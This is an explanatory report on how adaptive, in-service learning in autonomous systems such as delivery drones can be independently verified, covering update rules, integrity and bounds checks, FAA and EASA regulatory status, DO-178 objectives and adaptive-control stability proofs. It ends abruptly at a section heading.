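# Independent verification of online learning updates in deployed autonomous systems

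## Learning in service and what a check must establish

An autonomous system is a machine, such as a delivery drone or a driverless car, that carries out a task without a person steering each move. For much of the software in these machines, an engineer writes a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training procedure uses data to set them. The developer can then freeze the parameters, test the frozen version and submit it for approval, after which every copy in service uses the same numbers. Or the developer can leave some parameters free to change after approval, so that the machine adjusts to weather, wear or damage that nobody could measure beforehand. Once those parameters change, the software in service is no longer exactly the version that passed its tests. Independent verification means that people or equipment outside the developer's control check what has changed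 and whether the machine is still fit to operate.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) names both designs in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* of July 2024. "Learned AI" is static in the operating environment because its training ends before approval. "Learning AI" contains the learning mechanism and keeps changing in operation. For learning AI, the FAA writes, "it is not possible to qualify each version", so assurance has to address the learning itself, which the agency regards as a research topic. Learned system and learning system are plainer terms for the same two designs. Engineers often call what a learning system does online learning, meaning that it changes its parameters using data it gathers in operation. The FAA avoids this term because readers might wrongly assume it involves an internet connection.

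*Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study by Honeywell and NASA for the FAA, describes an adaptive system as one that adjusts its parameters, continuously or from time to time, in response to how the machine is actually performing. The study's example of a system that doesn't qualify is software that looks up its settings by airspeed and outside temperature. The settings change in flight, but someone worked out every entry in the table in advance. Software can also change in service through retraining elsewhere, as when a developer collects flight data from customers, retrains the software at the office and sends out a new version every month. The FAA still considers this a learned system rather than a learning one, because each version goes through assurance.

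### A single update

The flight controller of a hypothetical delivery drone has a fixed part, which steers along the route, and a learned part, which estimates the force of the wind so that the controller can counteract it. The learned part multiplies each of 24 patterns by its own coefficient and adds the results. The patterns never change after approval, but the drone corrects all 24 coefficients 50 times a second.

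Each correction is one update, and a fixed algorithm, the update rule, computes it. The simplest such rule is gradient descent:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L(\theta_t, d_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the list of 24 coefficients before update number $t$, $\theta_{t+1}$ is the list after it, and $d_t$ is the sensor data available at that moment. The error $L$ is a single number that measures how badly the coefficients account for the data, commonly half the squared gap between the predicted and measured forces. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ is a list of 24 slopes, one per coefficient, each giving the rate at which the error would grow if that coefficient rose a little. The step size $\eta$ is a small positive number, chosen by the developer, that sets how far one update moves the coefficients. The minus sign means that the coefficients move in the direction that reduces the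 error.

Suppose the model predicts a sideways force of 2.3 newtons and the sensor readings imply 2.0, a gap of 0.3. If the seventh coefficient's pattern has the value 0.5 at that moment, the slope for this coefficient is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. With a step size of 0.1, the coefficient falls by 0.015, say from 0.800 to 0.785. The other 23 coefficients change by the same rule, and the calculation repeats from the new values a fiftieth of a second later.

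In *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022) describe a real quadrotor at the California Institute of Technology that is similar to the invented drone. It carries a neural network, trained beforehand on 12 minutes of flight data, and a set of coefficients that mix the network's outputs. Only the coefficients change in flight. They argue that adapting the whole network on board would be too slow for the control loop and could produce unpredictable outputs that make the aircraft unstable. Their position controller ran at 50 cycles a second on a Raspberry Pi 4, a credit-card-sized computer, and the adaptation step took about 3 milliseconds.

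Their update rule is more elaborate than the formula above. It combines the error in the predicted force with the error in the drone's position, and it has an extra regularising term. The added complexity is useful because the updates form a feedback loop. A new coefficient changes the controller's push, which changes the flight, which supplies the data for the next update. O'Connell and colleagues note that gradient-based adaptation has well-known stability problems in such a loop, where a rule can look sensible at each step and still shake the aircraft.

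### From one control cycle to the life of a fleet

The time available limits how much can be checked. On the hypothetical drone, one control cycle lasts 20 milliseconds. No person can act that quickly, so onboard equipment has to do any checking, and if it shares the controller's computer, the two compete for processing time. The adaptive controller that O'Connell and colleagues built took 10 milliseconds to compute, which would leave about 10 milliseconds for a check. They also list reducing execution and communication delays among the ways to make their drone fly more precisely, so a check that delays the control loop would reduce precision.

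A 20-minute flight contains 60,000 updates. Each may be tiny and harmless by itself, but together they may move the coefficients far from any values the regulator saw. A remote pilot could order the drone to land during those 20 minutes, but only if something raises an alarm. Wilkinson and colleagues describe two relevant ways the learning can go wrong. The feedback may not settle on good values soon enough for safety, and it may follow noise in the signal instead of the aircraft's real motion.

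The coefficients do not change between flights, so an inspector can copy the records, recompute the updates and test the new coefficients in a simulator before the next take-off. The developer can also limit how far errors accumulate by starting every flight from the approved coefficients, so that nothing carries over beyond 60,000 updates. If the drone instead starts from the coefficients it had on landing, errors can build up for months. However, time on the ground costs money. The FAA similarly notes that the need to assure each version of a learned system limits how often a developer can issue new ones.

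If an operator has 500 drones and each makes six flights a day, the fleet goes through 180 million sets of coefficients daily. Each drone learns from its own weather and rotor wear, so an inspector who tests one learns only a little about the rest. Rare faults may show up only at the scale of a fleet, because only a fleet flies often enough. Over a fleet's years in service, conditions also drift away from what the developer assumed at approval, as routes change and parcels get heavier.

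### Integrity, behaviour and bounds

A check on a learning system can answer three questions, and what "verified" means for an update depends on which one the person using the word has in mind.

- Integrity: did the approved update rule produce this update from real sensor data?
- Behaviour: does the changed system still meet its requirements?
- Bounds: did the learned part stay within its authority limit, a fixed bound on how far it may move the system's output?

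Suppose the drone must keep within half a metre of its route, and its authority limit allows the learned part at most 3 newtons of sideways push. It hovers for two minutes in the lee of a tower block, where the approved rule, working on real data, fits the coefficients to the local eddies. When the drone rounds the corner into open wind, it swings a metre and a half off its route. The update passes an integrity check and the push never exceeds 3 newtons, but the drone still breaks its route limit. A loose accelerometer can lead to the same result. The rule runs correctly on readings that the sensor really produced, but the readings are bad, so this kind of integrity check does not show that the sensor is working properly.

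Conversely, an engineer at the manufacturer might find better coefficients in a simulation and load them overnight by radio. The next day the drone holds its route to within 20 centimetres and the learned part stays under its limit, but integrity still fails because the approved rule did not produce those coefficients. This matters because the regulator's confidence in any set of coefficients rests on its approval of the rule, and that approval will not cover the engineer's next upload.

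Whether the learned part of the controller stays within its authority limit does not determine whether the drone stays on course. If the wind pushes east with 2 newtons and a sign error makes the learned part add 2 more in the same direction, the fixed part has to counter 4 newtons. If it fails, the drone leaves its route even though the learned part stayed within the limit. In a gale, the best correction might be 3.5 newtons, which would keep the drone on course but exceed the limit.

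A limit that rules out a good correction can still be useful, because a check of bounds can sometimes replace a check of behaviour. If the developer can show that the fixed part holds the route against any push of up to 3 newtons from the learned part, in every wind that the approval covers, then any coefficients that stay within bounds meet that requirement. The drawback is that the learned part is too weak to help much in a gale, when help is most valuable.

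The checks also need different evidence. Checking bounds takes one comparison per cycle, which a simple device can make within 20 milliseconds. Checking integrity requires the starting coefficients, the sensor data and the rule's settings. A checker uses these to replay the updates, recomputing them to see whether the same coefficients come out. In O'Connell and colleagues' system, running the network took about 3.5 milliseconds and the update took 3. At those speeds, replaying 60,000 updates on the same small computer would take six and a half minutes, which is feasible between flights.

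Replay only works if the same inputs always give the same result. Wilkinson and colleagues quote a warning that a program running several threads at once can produce different outputs from identical inputs, depending on the order in which the threads reach shared memory, so a developer who wants replayable updates has to design for them.

Behaviour is the hardest of the three to verify, since it concerns winds the drone has not yet flown in. Wilkinson and colleagues add that nobody can predict the performance of an adaptive system without knowing its learning history. An inspector can test today's coefficients in a simulator without that history, but to predict how the drone will behave an hour into its next flight, with the rule still running, the inspector needs much of the same record that replay needs.

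### Verification, validation and independence

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. NASA's *IV&V Overview* (independent verification and validation) frames verification as the question "Are we building the product right?" and validation as the question "Are we building the right product?" The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) defines the terms more formally in its standard IEEE 1012-2024, which IEEE (2025) lists as the active edition. Under that standard, verification determines whether the products of a development activity conform to the activity's requirements, and validation determines whether the product satisfies its intended use and its users' needs.

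Checking the drone's integrity, behaviour and bounds is verification, because each check compares the machine with something already written down. Validation means checking whether half a metre was the right figure for a street with balconies. For a learning system, it also covers the choice of error measure $L$. The drone's rule reduces the error in predicted force, and it can do so flawlessly even if $L$ leaves out the parcel, which matters to the customer, and the noise, which matters to the neighbours.

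NASA credits IEEE with dividing checkers' independence into technical, managerial and financial kinds. A National Academies committee gave a fuller account in its 1993 study of the Space Shuttle's flight software. According to the National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, technical independence requires checkers who took no part in the development and who form their own understanding of the problem. They should also use their own tools, or put any they share with the developer through extra tests, because a shared tool can mask an error. In a replay, an inspector who recomputes the drone's updates with the manufacturer's own program may reproduce the program's bugs and find a perfect match.

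Managerial independence means that a separate organisation is responsible for the check and decides what to examine, by what methods, when, and which problems to pursue. Financial independence means that the developer does not control the budget for the check, and so cannot block an unwelcome inquiry by withholding funds. NASA's *SWE-141*, an entry in the agency's software engineering handbook, also requires that the checking organisation not be part of a company associated with the developer, and disqualifies it for even a perceived conflict of interest.

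Real arrangements have these qualities to different degrees. The National Academies committee reported that, for the Trident submarine programme, one naval laboratory wrote the software and another checked it, under separate management and funding. Outside companies checked the Shuttle's software, but they reported to NASA at the same level as the development contractors, which the committee considered a weaker form of independence. A team inside the developer's company but under a different manager keeps some independence, though it shares the company's culture and interest in profit. If the team reports to the same managers as the developers, the only remaining safeguard is its own diligence.

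The committee also reports that, in the US Air Force's experience, the further a checking team was from daily development, the longer its findings took to get back. This delay becomes an extreme problem with a learning system, because no outside organisation can respond within a control cycle. An outside organisation can, however, design or test a runtime monitor, which is an onboard device that monitors the drone, and do the slower work itself after landing.

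A verifier with separate staff, managers and budgets can still depend on the developer for evidence. Checkers of ordinary software can examine the code themselves, but the drone's sensor readings and past coefficients survive only if something recorded them in flight. If the manufacturer owns the recorder and can edit its contents, even an independent inspector has to trust the manufacturer's account of what happened. Independent verification of online learning therefore also requires that the developer not be the only source of evidence.

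## What the rules allow a system to change after approval

Civil aviation rules let a manufacturer change an approved aircraft if the manufacturer works out what the change affects and verifies the result. An inspector can then compare the changed aircraft with a written specification. A learning system changes itself without anyone proposing the change, which causes many of the difficulties regulators have with it.

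In the United States, the legal requirements are in Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and industry standards describe how to meet them. Wilkinson and colleagues' study for the FAA concentrates on three of these standards: ARP-4754A for the development of aircraft and their systems, ARP-4761 for safety assessment, and DO-178 for software. The FAA recognises ARP-4754A and DO-178 in advisory circulars, which describe one acceptable way to comply and leave a manufacturer free to propose another. That freedom may be limited in practice. In *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, the NASA engineer Jacklin (2008) observes that nobody had defined an alternative to DO-178B, the edition then current, so people generally treated its guidelines as requirements.

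### Changes that someone proposes

Under ARP-4754A, a manufacturer that wants to modify an approved aircraft starts with an impact analysis, which estimates how the modification affects the original safety assessments. After verifying the modified item, the manufacturer confirms or revises that analysis and records the outcome in the certification documents.

The maker of the hypothetical delivery drone could follow this procedure to replace the 24 patterns in its wind model, but not to update the coefficients, which change 50 times a second. If every update counted as a modification, a 20-minute flight would require 60,000 impact analyses. An approval that permits learning would therefore have to cover the updates before they happen.

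Aviation already approves some changes in advance through gain scheduling, in which the controller looks up its settings, or gains, in a table that engineers filled in before approval. Jacklin describes this as the most common adaptive technique in use. It can be certified because engineers can test each set of gains at the condition they chose it for. If the conditions in the table are spaced closely enough, the technique can handle almost any set of conditions that engineers can list beforehand.

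A wing can lose any part of its surface and a rudder can jam at any angle, so no finite table can cover every kind of damage. Jacklin gives this and the need to recover from violent upsets as the reasons for letting a controller learn in flight. He also warns that a controller that can adjust quickly enough to save a damaged aircraft can make a healthy one unflyable if its software malfunctions.

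A learned system changes only when its developer releases a new version, so the inspector always knows which version is flying. The FAA would handle whatever happens between versions through its continued operational safety programme, which monitors the approved system in service. If conditions move outside the range the developer originally considered, the programme would deal with the problem as it does for conventional equipment.

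### The FAA's reasons for assuring the learning itself

Conventional approval depends on a chain of requirements, in which a designer derives each component's requirements from those for the whole aircraft and can explain how the lower ones satisfy the higher ones. The FAA notes that machine learning already breaks this chain, because nobody can trace a neural network's thousands of weights back to particular aircraft requirements. If the weights are fixed after training, the developer can at least test the same weights that will be used on every flight. If the system keeps learning in operation, its weights can change after they are tested.

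The FAA concludes that assurance has to be built into either the system's operating environment or the learning process instead, but it doesn't work out a design for either. For the delivery drone, the first might mean a runtime monitor that orders a landing when the drone strays from its route. The second might mean testing each new set of coefficients before the controller may use it, and the test would have to fit into a 20-millisecond control cycle.

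The FAA is concerned that a system may learn something inaccurate, or something true only where it learned it, and become less safe than the version that passed its tests. A drone that adapts to the eddies behind a tower block is an example. The FAA writes that learning systems may need new regulations, such as active performance monitoring and recurrent certification.

The value of recurrent certification would depend on what the system carries over between flights. If the drone starts every flight from the approved coefficients, an inspector renewing the certificate would find little new in the coefficients. If it keeps what it learned, six 20-minute flights a day would produce 360,000 updates, or about 131 million a year, and an inspector at an annual renewal would see only the final result. The drone could have flown badly in March and recovered by December without the inspector noticing,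 unless someone had kept a record.

None of this is close to becoming policy. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA calls methods for learning systems "a lower priority" and says further research must come before any focused work. It expects the subject to stay at the discovery stage for more than three years, until at least mid-2027. By comparison, it thinks internationally harmonised methods for learned systems in highly critical functions might be possible within three to five years.

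The FAA's planned publications follow the same order of priorities. The FAA scheduled a draft policy statement and a draft policy memo on AI in aircraft for the end of 2024, and position papers on specific uses for early 2026. It gave no date for an advisory circular or for the standard that SAE and EUROCAE, the American and European standards bodies, are writing together. The FAA describes that standard as covering only learned AI, so a company with a learning system would still lack an agreed method after the standard is published.

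Until general guidance exists, the FAA sets criteria for each project separately. An issue paper records what the agency and the applicant have agreed, and special conditions then document the final criteria so later projects can use them. The agency wants companies to begin with low-risk uses. Its existing software scale has five design assurance levels, based on how severe a failure would be, from catastrophic to no safety effect. The FAA suggests that level D, the second lowest, may be appropriate on small uncrewed aircraft even for systems that could lead to loss of control.

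That makes a delivery drone a more plausible first candidate than an airliner. But a lower level is not enough to make the drone's learning approvable, because it reduces the amount of evidence required without showing what evidence would count. The FAA sets out this gradual route mainly for learned systems.

### The software objectives that become harder

Under DO-178, the developer turns system requirements into high-level software requirements, then into low-level requirements, source code and finally the executable code that runs on the aircraft. At each step the developer checks the result against the step before. The developer then tests the executable code against the requirements and measures how much of the software those tests exercised.

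Wilkinson and colleagues reviewed the objectives of DO-178B and its successor DO-178C for one example adaptive flight controller. They describe some objectives as "difficult" but do not report that any fails outright. They consider the exercise unfinished because limited resources left them unable to decide about some objectives. The table lists the main difficulties they found.

| What the developer must show | Why learning makes it harder | Remedy that Wilkinson and colleagues suggest |
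|---|---|---|
| The requirements break down into code without losing safety properties | The learned values depend on operating history, so it is hard to specify everything the software will do | Reuse the system's mathematical models as software requirements |
| Every requirement traces to code, and all code to a requirement | It is hard to show that the trace covers all intended behaviour and that nothing unintended remains | Use formal methods to show that safety properties survive each step |
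| The software stays within the computer's time and memory | The worst case is harder to find across all learned values | Set resource limits and monitor them during operation |
| The code works in normal and abnormal conditions | Tests would have to span both the inputs and the learned values | Add simulation, and group learned values into classes that behave alike |
| The tests state the correct expected results | The correct output depends on the learned values and on whether learning has settled | Use formal methods to work out the expected results |
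| The tests exercise the whole structure of the code | Running every part of the code does not exercise every learned value | Analyse all program paths, and develop a new measure of coverage |

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving that a design or program has a stated property, so the developer doesn't have to infer it from a sample of tests.

A few objectives apply more or less unchanged to adaptive systems. Wilkinson and colleagues judge that building the executable code and loading it into the target computer is no harder for an adaptive system. They say only "possibly" or "might" for conformance to coding standards, the separation of software partitions, the completeness of software integration and the correctness of test results. These objectives mostly concern whether the developer did the work properly, while the hard ones concern what the software will do once it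 starts learning.

Ordinary coverage analysis measures whether the tests have run every statement and taken every decision in the code. That measure is inadequate for the drone's update rule, which might consist of a few lines that multiply and add. A single short flight could run all of those lines, yet each of the 24 coefficients could have almost any value. Jacklin describes the common practice of simulating every combination of a few test values per parameter. With five test values for each coefficient, the drone would need 5²⁴ simulations, or about 60 million billion. At a thousand simulations a second, they would take nearly two million years, and they would cover only one wind condition and one payload.

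Jacklin reports that NASA's Langley Research Center built a tool called RASCLE that avoids running the full grid. It finds the direction in which changes to the parameters reduce stability fastest and searches there for unstable regions. If a weakness lies in that direction, RASCLE needs far fewer runs than the grid to find it, but a search that finds nothing does not rule out a weakness elsewhere.

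Predicting the correct result of a test is a different problem, because the result depends on what the system has already learned. Wilkinson and colleagues note, however, that their example controller is deterministic if the starting conditions, including the learned values, are fully defined, so the uncertainty comes from missing information and not from chance. If the drone recorded its coefficients, an inspector could compute what it should have done from that point. This would give the expected result for one recorded state, but not for every state the drone might reach.

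### Two assessments of the gap

Jacklin had made a similar assessment eight years earlier. He summarised DO-178B under 25 headings and marked six as more difficult for adaptive systems:

- performance requirements
- software requirements
- the verification plan
- test cases and procedures
- life-cycle data
- the plan for certification

The other 19, including quality assurance, problem reports and the source code itself, seemed to him no harder than for conventional software.

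The two assessments disagree in places. Jacklin marks traceability and the qualification of software tools as no harder, while Wilkinson and colleagues list difficulties with both. This may be partly because Jacklin's headings mostly name documents that a developer has to provide, while Wilkinson and colleagues asked what the evidence behind them would have to show. A developer of a learning system can write a traceability document as easily as any other developer, but it is harder to show that the document accounts for behaviour the system has yet to learn. Jacklin's count of six out of 25 is therefore a poor guide to how much of the standard a learning system could satisfy, especially as he combined similar topics under his own headings. Both assessments are engineers' judgements, and neither is based on following a learning system through certification.

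Jacklin reports that some developers disagreed at the time, arguing that existing methods could satisfy every guideline in DO-178B, even for adaptive software. He accepts that a developer can produce the required documents, but objects that DO-178B contains no measure of whether a verification plan is good enough. The FAA and its designated engineering representatives, who review software for approval, have to judge that case by case. For conventional software they can draw on earlier approvals, but for adaptive flight control in civil airspace there were none apart from gain scheduling.

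The first difficulty is writing the requirements. Engineers specify an ordinary controller partly by its gain margin and phase margin, which measure how much extra amplification or delay the control loop can tolerate before it becomes unstable. Both are defined for a controller that stays the same. According to Jacklin, there was no accepted equivalent for a controller that changes its own gains. If a mistake in the requirements is found only in final testing, the developer has to repeat the design, verification and integration that followed from it.

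Jacklin considers the central gap to be the lack of a reliable procedure for showing that the learning reaches suitable values in an acceptable time. One obstacle is that there may be no single set of correct values to check against. If two of the drone's patterns always rise and fall together, the rule can increase one coefficient and reduce the other without changing the predicted wind, so an inspector cannot judge the coefficients by how far they are from their true values.

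A controller that works well can also interfere with learning, because it leaves few errors for the learning rule to learn from. The data is then largely sensor noise, and the rule may start fitting its coefficients to that noise. Engineers can add small deliberate disturbances to the controls, which improves learning but makes the flight less steady, or they can switch off learning when the error is small. Jacklin adds that a larger step size speeds up learning but often causes oscillation, and that designers have to find a workable compromise by trial and error. This complicates certification because a test plan needs values fixed in advance.

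Jacklin doubts that mathematical proofs of stability will fill the gap. The standard proofs depend on a model of the aircraft that damage may invalidate, and they guarantee that the system will eventually settle but not how soon. He adds that most certification engineers cannot follow such proofs and may hesitate to rely on them. He expects high-fidelity simulation to provide much of the evidence, because DO-178B already allows credit for it. The developer then has to prove that the simulator is accurate enough, particularly for conditions such as severe wing damage that nobody can safely reproduce in flight.

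### Approving limits on what the system may learn

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that software assurance alone cannot make an adaptive system safe. They would have the developer decide first, for the system as a whole, what learning may and may not do. The developer would then design the limits in, and use DO-178C to verify that the software respects them. For their example controller, they list five objectives:

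- During development, establish that the learning will be stable and will settle, and write down the assumptions on which this depends.
- In flight, check that the assumptions still hold and that the learning is in fact stable, and recover if it is not.
- Let the adaptive part control the aircraft only when appropriate.
- Prevent dangerous jolts when the adaptive part switches on or off, for instance by fading between controllers.
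- Stop the system from adapting to noise, or drifting away from a good solution when the data contain nothing useful.

Several of these turn the problems Jacklin describes into design requirements. To keep the drone from learning noise, its designer could add a dead band, a range of small inputs that leave the coefficients unchanged. To avoid a poor start, the designer could run the learning in the background before letting it affect the controls.

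They also recommend that each learned parameter have a known range that the developer can verify, and that the system detect when a parameter leaves its range and switch to a fallback. This differs from an authority limit, which restricts what the learned part sends to the motors. If each of the drone's 24 coefficients could contribute at most half a newton, together they could still add up to 12 newtons, four times the authority limit of 3. Very large coefficients can also cancel each other out, producing a harmless push until the wind changes. The drone would therefore need limits on the coefficients to reduce the set of possible systems, and a limit on the output to contain the damage any of them can do.

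With these measures in place, Wilkinson and colleagues think that adaptive systems could fit within the existing regulatory framework without major change. The FAA was later more cautious, writing that learning systems may need new regulations. The two views are closer than they sound, because Wilkinson and colleagues were considering a particular controller with restrictions on what it could learn, while the FAA was writing about learning systems in general. Their study also carries a notice that it does not constitute FAA policy.

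They are more confident in the framework than in the tools. To make verification manageable, they want a way to divide all possible learned values into a small number of classes, so that testing one member of a class would cover the rest. They also want a way to measure how much of the learned range the verification has covered. They acknowledge that neither technique was known, and that not all the tools were available for showing that the final executable code meets its requirements or that its calculations always finish on time. They recommend trying the whole approach on a real adaptive system, including flight tests.

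Jacklin suggests that developers who can't wait for the tools ask less of the learning. A narrower specification leaves fewer conditions to verify but reduces the benefit. He also asks whether the adaptive software should always be active or only when a pilot switches it on, since a pilot aid might qualify for a less demanding safety category. His example is an autopilot button that levels the wings and could recover an aircraft from 75 degrees of roll and 50 degrees of pitch. It was approved as part of the autopilot, as a tool for the pilot. The comparison is only partial, because Jacklin distinguishes this autopilot from an automatic adaptive controller. It would also be hard to apply to a delivery drone, which has no pilot on board to switch the software on.

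### European rules still in draft

In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) describes four levels of AI, classified by the role left to people. Level 0 systems handle information automatically, with no link to decisions. Level 1 systems assist a person. Level 2 systems act automatically under human oversight. Level 3 systems, which EASA calls advanced automation, operate with little or no human intervention in real time.

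These levels do not show whether a system learns in service. A drone that flies itself with frozen parameters could be Level 3, while an advisory tool that keeps adjusting to its user could be Level 1. An inspector would find it much easier to establish what software was running on the drone than on the tool.

EASA's current guidance began as a series of concept papers. Issue 02, dated 6 March 2024 in Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, covers machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. EASA describes it as a usable set of objectives, but not yet as definitive or detailed guidance. It can still affect a project, because EASA may refer to it in a certification review item, a document that sets out what the agency expects from a particular applicant.

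The agency began turning this guidance into regulation with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025. EASA presents it as a response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, a general law that entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in phases. EASA has to fit the Act's requirements for trustworthy AI into aviation's system of certification and oversight. The proposal sets out a general framework for AI assurance, human factors and ethics at Levels 1 and 2, and imposes no obligations yet. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the comment period closed in March 2026 and that the agency's responses were still outstanding in September. EASA plans a second proposal to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

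Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025) reports that the November proposal covers both supervised and unsupervised learning. In supervised learning, the training data include the right answers, while in unsupervised learning the algorithm looks for patterns in data without them. A developer can do either in an office and freeze the result before approval. Including unsupervised learning in the proposal therefore does not by itself permit an aircraft to keep learning in service without anyone watching.

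The same caution applies to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. EASA added this technique, among others, in Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, published on 3 June 2026. A developer can train a controller this way in a simulator and then fix it permanently. In its announcement, EASA (2026) said that the paper also explores Level 3 and operations in which the human user is remote or absent, but did not mention learning in service or an independent function to oversee Level 3 systems. EASA took comments until 12 August 2026, and the document remains a proposal for guidance.

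EASA's conference paper proposes questions about how the developer will detect degraded performance, drifting data and unexpected behaviour after deployment. It also suggests that authorities consider what documents, test evidence and audit access they need, and which matters "may need independent assessment". These are topics for early discussion between authorities and applicants and are not binding.

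The paper is more specific about AI tools that approved organisations use in their own work. EASA would not necessarily require an organisation to qualify a tool if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output for safety without that verification, the organisation should qualify the tool to a standard that matches the risk. For example, a drone operator that used an AI program to review each day's coefficients and release the fleet for the next morning would have to qualify the program, unless someone else independently verified its conclusions.

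## What can be proved or inferred about a system that keeps changing

When a regulator approves a learning system, most of the parameter values it will use don't exist yet. A developer can still prove that every set of values the update rule produces will have a certain property, as long as the proof's assumptions hold. Otherwise the developer has to test some versions and infer how the rest will behave.

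### A stability proof for the update rule

The most common way to prove that a fixed controller is stable is Lyapunov's second method, which Jacklin summarises. The engineer looks for a quantity $V$, calculated from the machine's state, that is positive whenever the machine is away from its target and never increases as the machine moves. $V$ is like the energy of a marble rolling in a bowl, which limits how high the marble can climb. A learning controller's coefficients also change, so $V$ has to include their error.

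For the sideways motion of the hypothetical delivery drone, the standard analysis starts from this equation:

$$\dot e = Ae + B\tilde W^\top \varphi$$

- $e$ is the tracking error, here two numbers: the drone's distance from its route and its sideways speed. The dot means rate of change.
- $A$ is a 2×2 matrix describing how the error evolves under the fixed part of the controller. Engineers choose that part so that every error dies away when there is no wind.
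- $\varphi$ is the list of the 24 pattern values at that moment.
- $\tilde W = W - \hat W$ is the gap between the true coefficients $W$, which the proof takes to be constant, and the drone's current estimates $\hat W$.
- $B$ describes how a sideways force changes the error.

The product $\tilde W^\top\varphi$ is therefore the wind force that the learned part has failed to cancel. The update rule is

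$$\frac{d\hat W}{dt} = \Gamma \varphi e^\top P B$$

where $\Gamma$ is a diagonal matrix with one positive learning speed for each coefficient. To find $P$, the designer picks a symmetric matrix $Q$ for which $e^\top Qe$ is positive whenever $e$ is not zero, and solves $A^\top P + PA = -Q$. Because $A$ makes errors die away, there is always exactly one solution, and $e^\top Pe$ is positive in the same way. Each coefficient then changes in proportion to its own pattern's value and to a weighted tracking error.

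The proof uses

$$V = e^\top Pe + \operatorname{tr}(\tilde W^\top \Gamma^{-1}\tilde W)$$

The trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. For a single direction of motion, the second term is just the sum of the squared coefficient gaps, each divided by its learning speed. Differentiating gives

$$\dot V = e^\top(A^\top P + PA)e + 2e^\top PB\tilde W^\top\varphi + 2\operatorname{tr}\!\left(\tilde W^\top\Gamma^{-1}\frac{d\tilde W}{dt}\right)$$

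The first term equals $-e^\top Qe$. Since $W$ is constant, the gap $\tilde W$ shrinks at the rate at which $\hat W$ grows, so the third term becomes $-2e^\top PB\tilde W^\top\varphi$ and cancels the second. What remains is

$$\dot V = -e^\top Qe$$

So $V$ never increases, and its starting value limits how large the tracking error and the coefficient gap can grow. $V$ also falls whenever there is a tracking error, but it can't fall below zero. If the pattern values stay bounded, the tracking error must therefore approach zero. The inspector doesn't need to know $W$, so one proof covers every constant wind that the 24 patterns can represent.

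Replacing each matrix with a single number shows how much protection this gives. Let the speed error follow $\dot e = -2e + \tilde w\varphi$, with learning speed $\gamma$ and $P = 1$. Then $V = e^2 + \tilde w^2/\gamma$ and $\dot V = -4e^2$. If the drone starts with no speed error but its coefficient is wrong by 3, the proof guarantees only that the speed error stays below $3/\sqrt\gamma$, which is 3 metres per second for $\gamma = 1$ and 0.3 for $\gamma = 100$. Faster learning tightens this bound but raises the risk of the oscillation that Jacklin warns about. A controller that satisfies this proof can still exceed a half-metre route limit before it settles.

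### Where the assumptions fail

The proof assumes that learning is continuous, but the drone learns in steps. Under the gradient rule described earlier, one update multiplies the prediction error for the same patterns by $1 - \eta\varphi^\top\varphi$. With a step size $\eta$ of 0.1 and all 24 patterns at 0.5, the multiplier is 0.4, so the error shrinks by 60% with each update. If all 24 patterns are at 1, the multiplier is −1.4, so the error changes sign and grows in size by 40% with each update. A designer can prevent this by reducing the step size when the patterns are large, but the continuous proof doesn't show that this is necessary.

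The proof also assumes that the wind force is exactly some fixed mix of the 24 patterns. Real wind leaves a remainder $d$, which changes the result in the one-number version to $\dot V = -4e^2 + 2ed$. If the remainder can reach 0.2, $V$ is certain to fall only while the tracking error exceeds 0.1. Below that, $V$ can rise. Because the tracking error is then small, a sustained rise has to come from the coefficients, which could drift for months while the drone appeared to fly well.

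Parameter projection is the usual remedy. After each update, the controller moves any coefficient that has left its permitted range back to the nearest permitted value. If the true coefficients lie inside the range, this can only bring the estimates closer to them, so projection never increases $V$. If the remainder is also bounded, the coefficients stay bounded and the tracking error settles into a band around zero. This is a mathematical reason to use known parameter ranges, as Wilkinson and colleagues recommended. But the argument no longer applies if a chipped rotor blade moves the true coefficients outside the range.

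A more serious problem is motion that the model leaves out. The equations above assume that the commanded force acts immediately, but motors take time to change speed and airframes bend. *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1982) investigated a wide class of adaptive controllers under such unmodelled dynamics, with disturbances added to the measured output. Their follow-up report, *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1983), traces the problem to two "infinite-gain operators" in the equations that govern the errors. An operator turns one signal into another, and infinite gain means that the output can be any number of times larger than the input. An integrator is a simple example, because a constant input of 1 makes its output grow for ever.

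An adaptive controller can make a machine unstable even when its stability proof is valid for a simplified model of that machine. If the controller faces an error it cannot remove, its update rule keeps reacting to the error and may keep strengthening the controller's response. A stronger response does no harm in the model. In a machine with slow motors, however, each correction arrives late, and beyond a certain strength the late corrections make the swings larger.

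The finding was contentious. When the journal version appeared in 1985, an editor wrote in a note that the paper had been much discussed for years, and the journal printed a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström after it.

Later work recovered part of the guarantee. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues use a smooth form of projection to prove robustness to unmodelled dynamics. When a parameter is at the boundary of its range, they can apply the well-understood properties of linear systems. Their result holds for linear machines that do not change over time and whose sensors can measure their full state. An MIT thesis, *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, describes obtaining practically meaningful stability margins for adaptive systems as a problem open since the early 1980s, and offers a solution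 for the same kind of machine. A drone carrying a shifting parcel in gusty wind is not obviously of that kind, so its developer would have to argue that the linear model is close enough.

### Accurate flight with wrong coefficients

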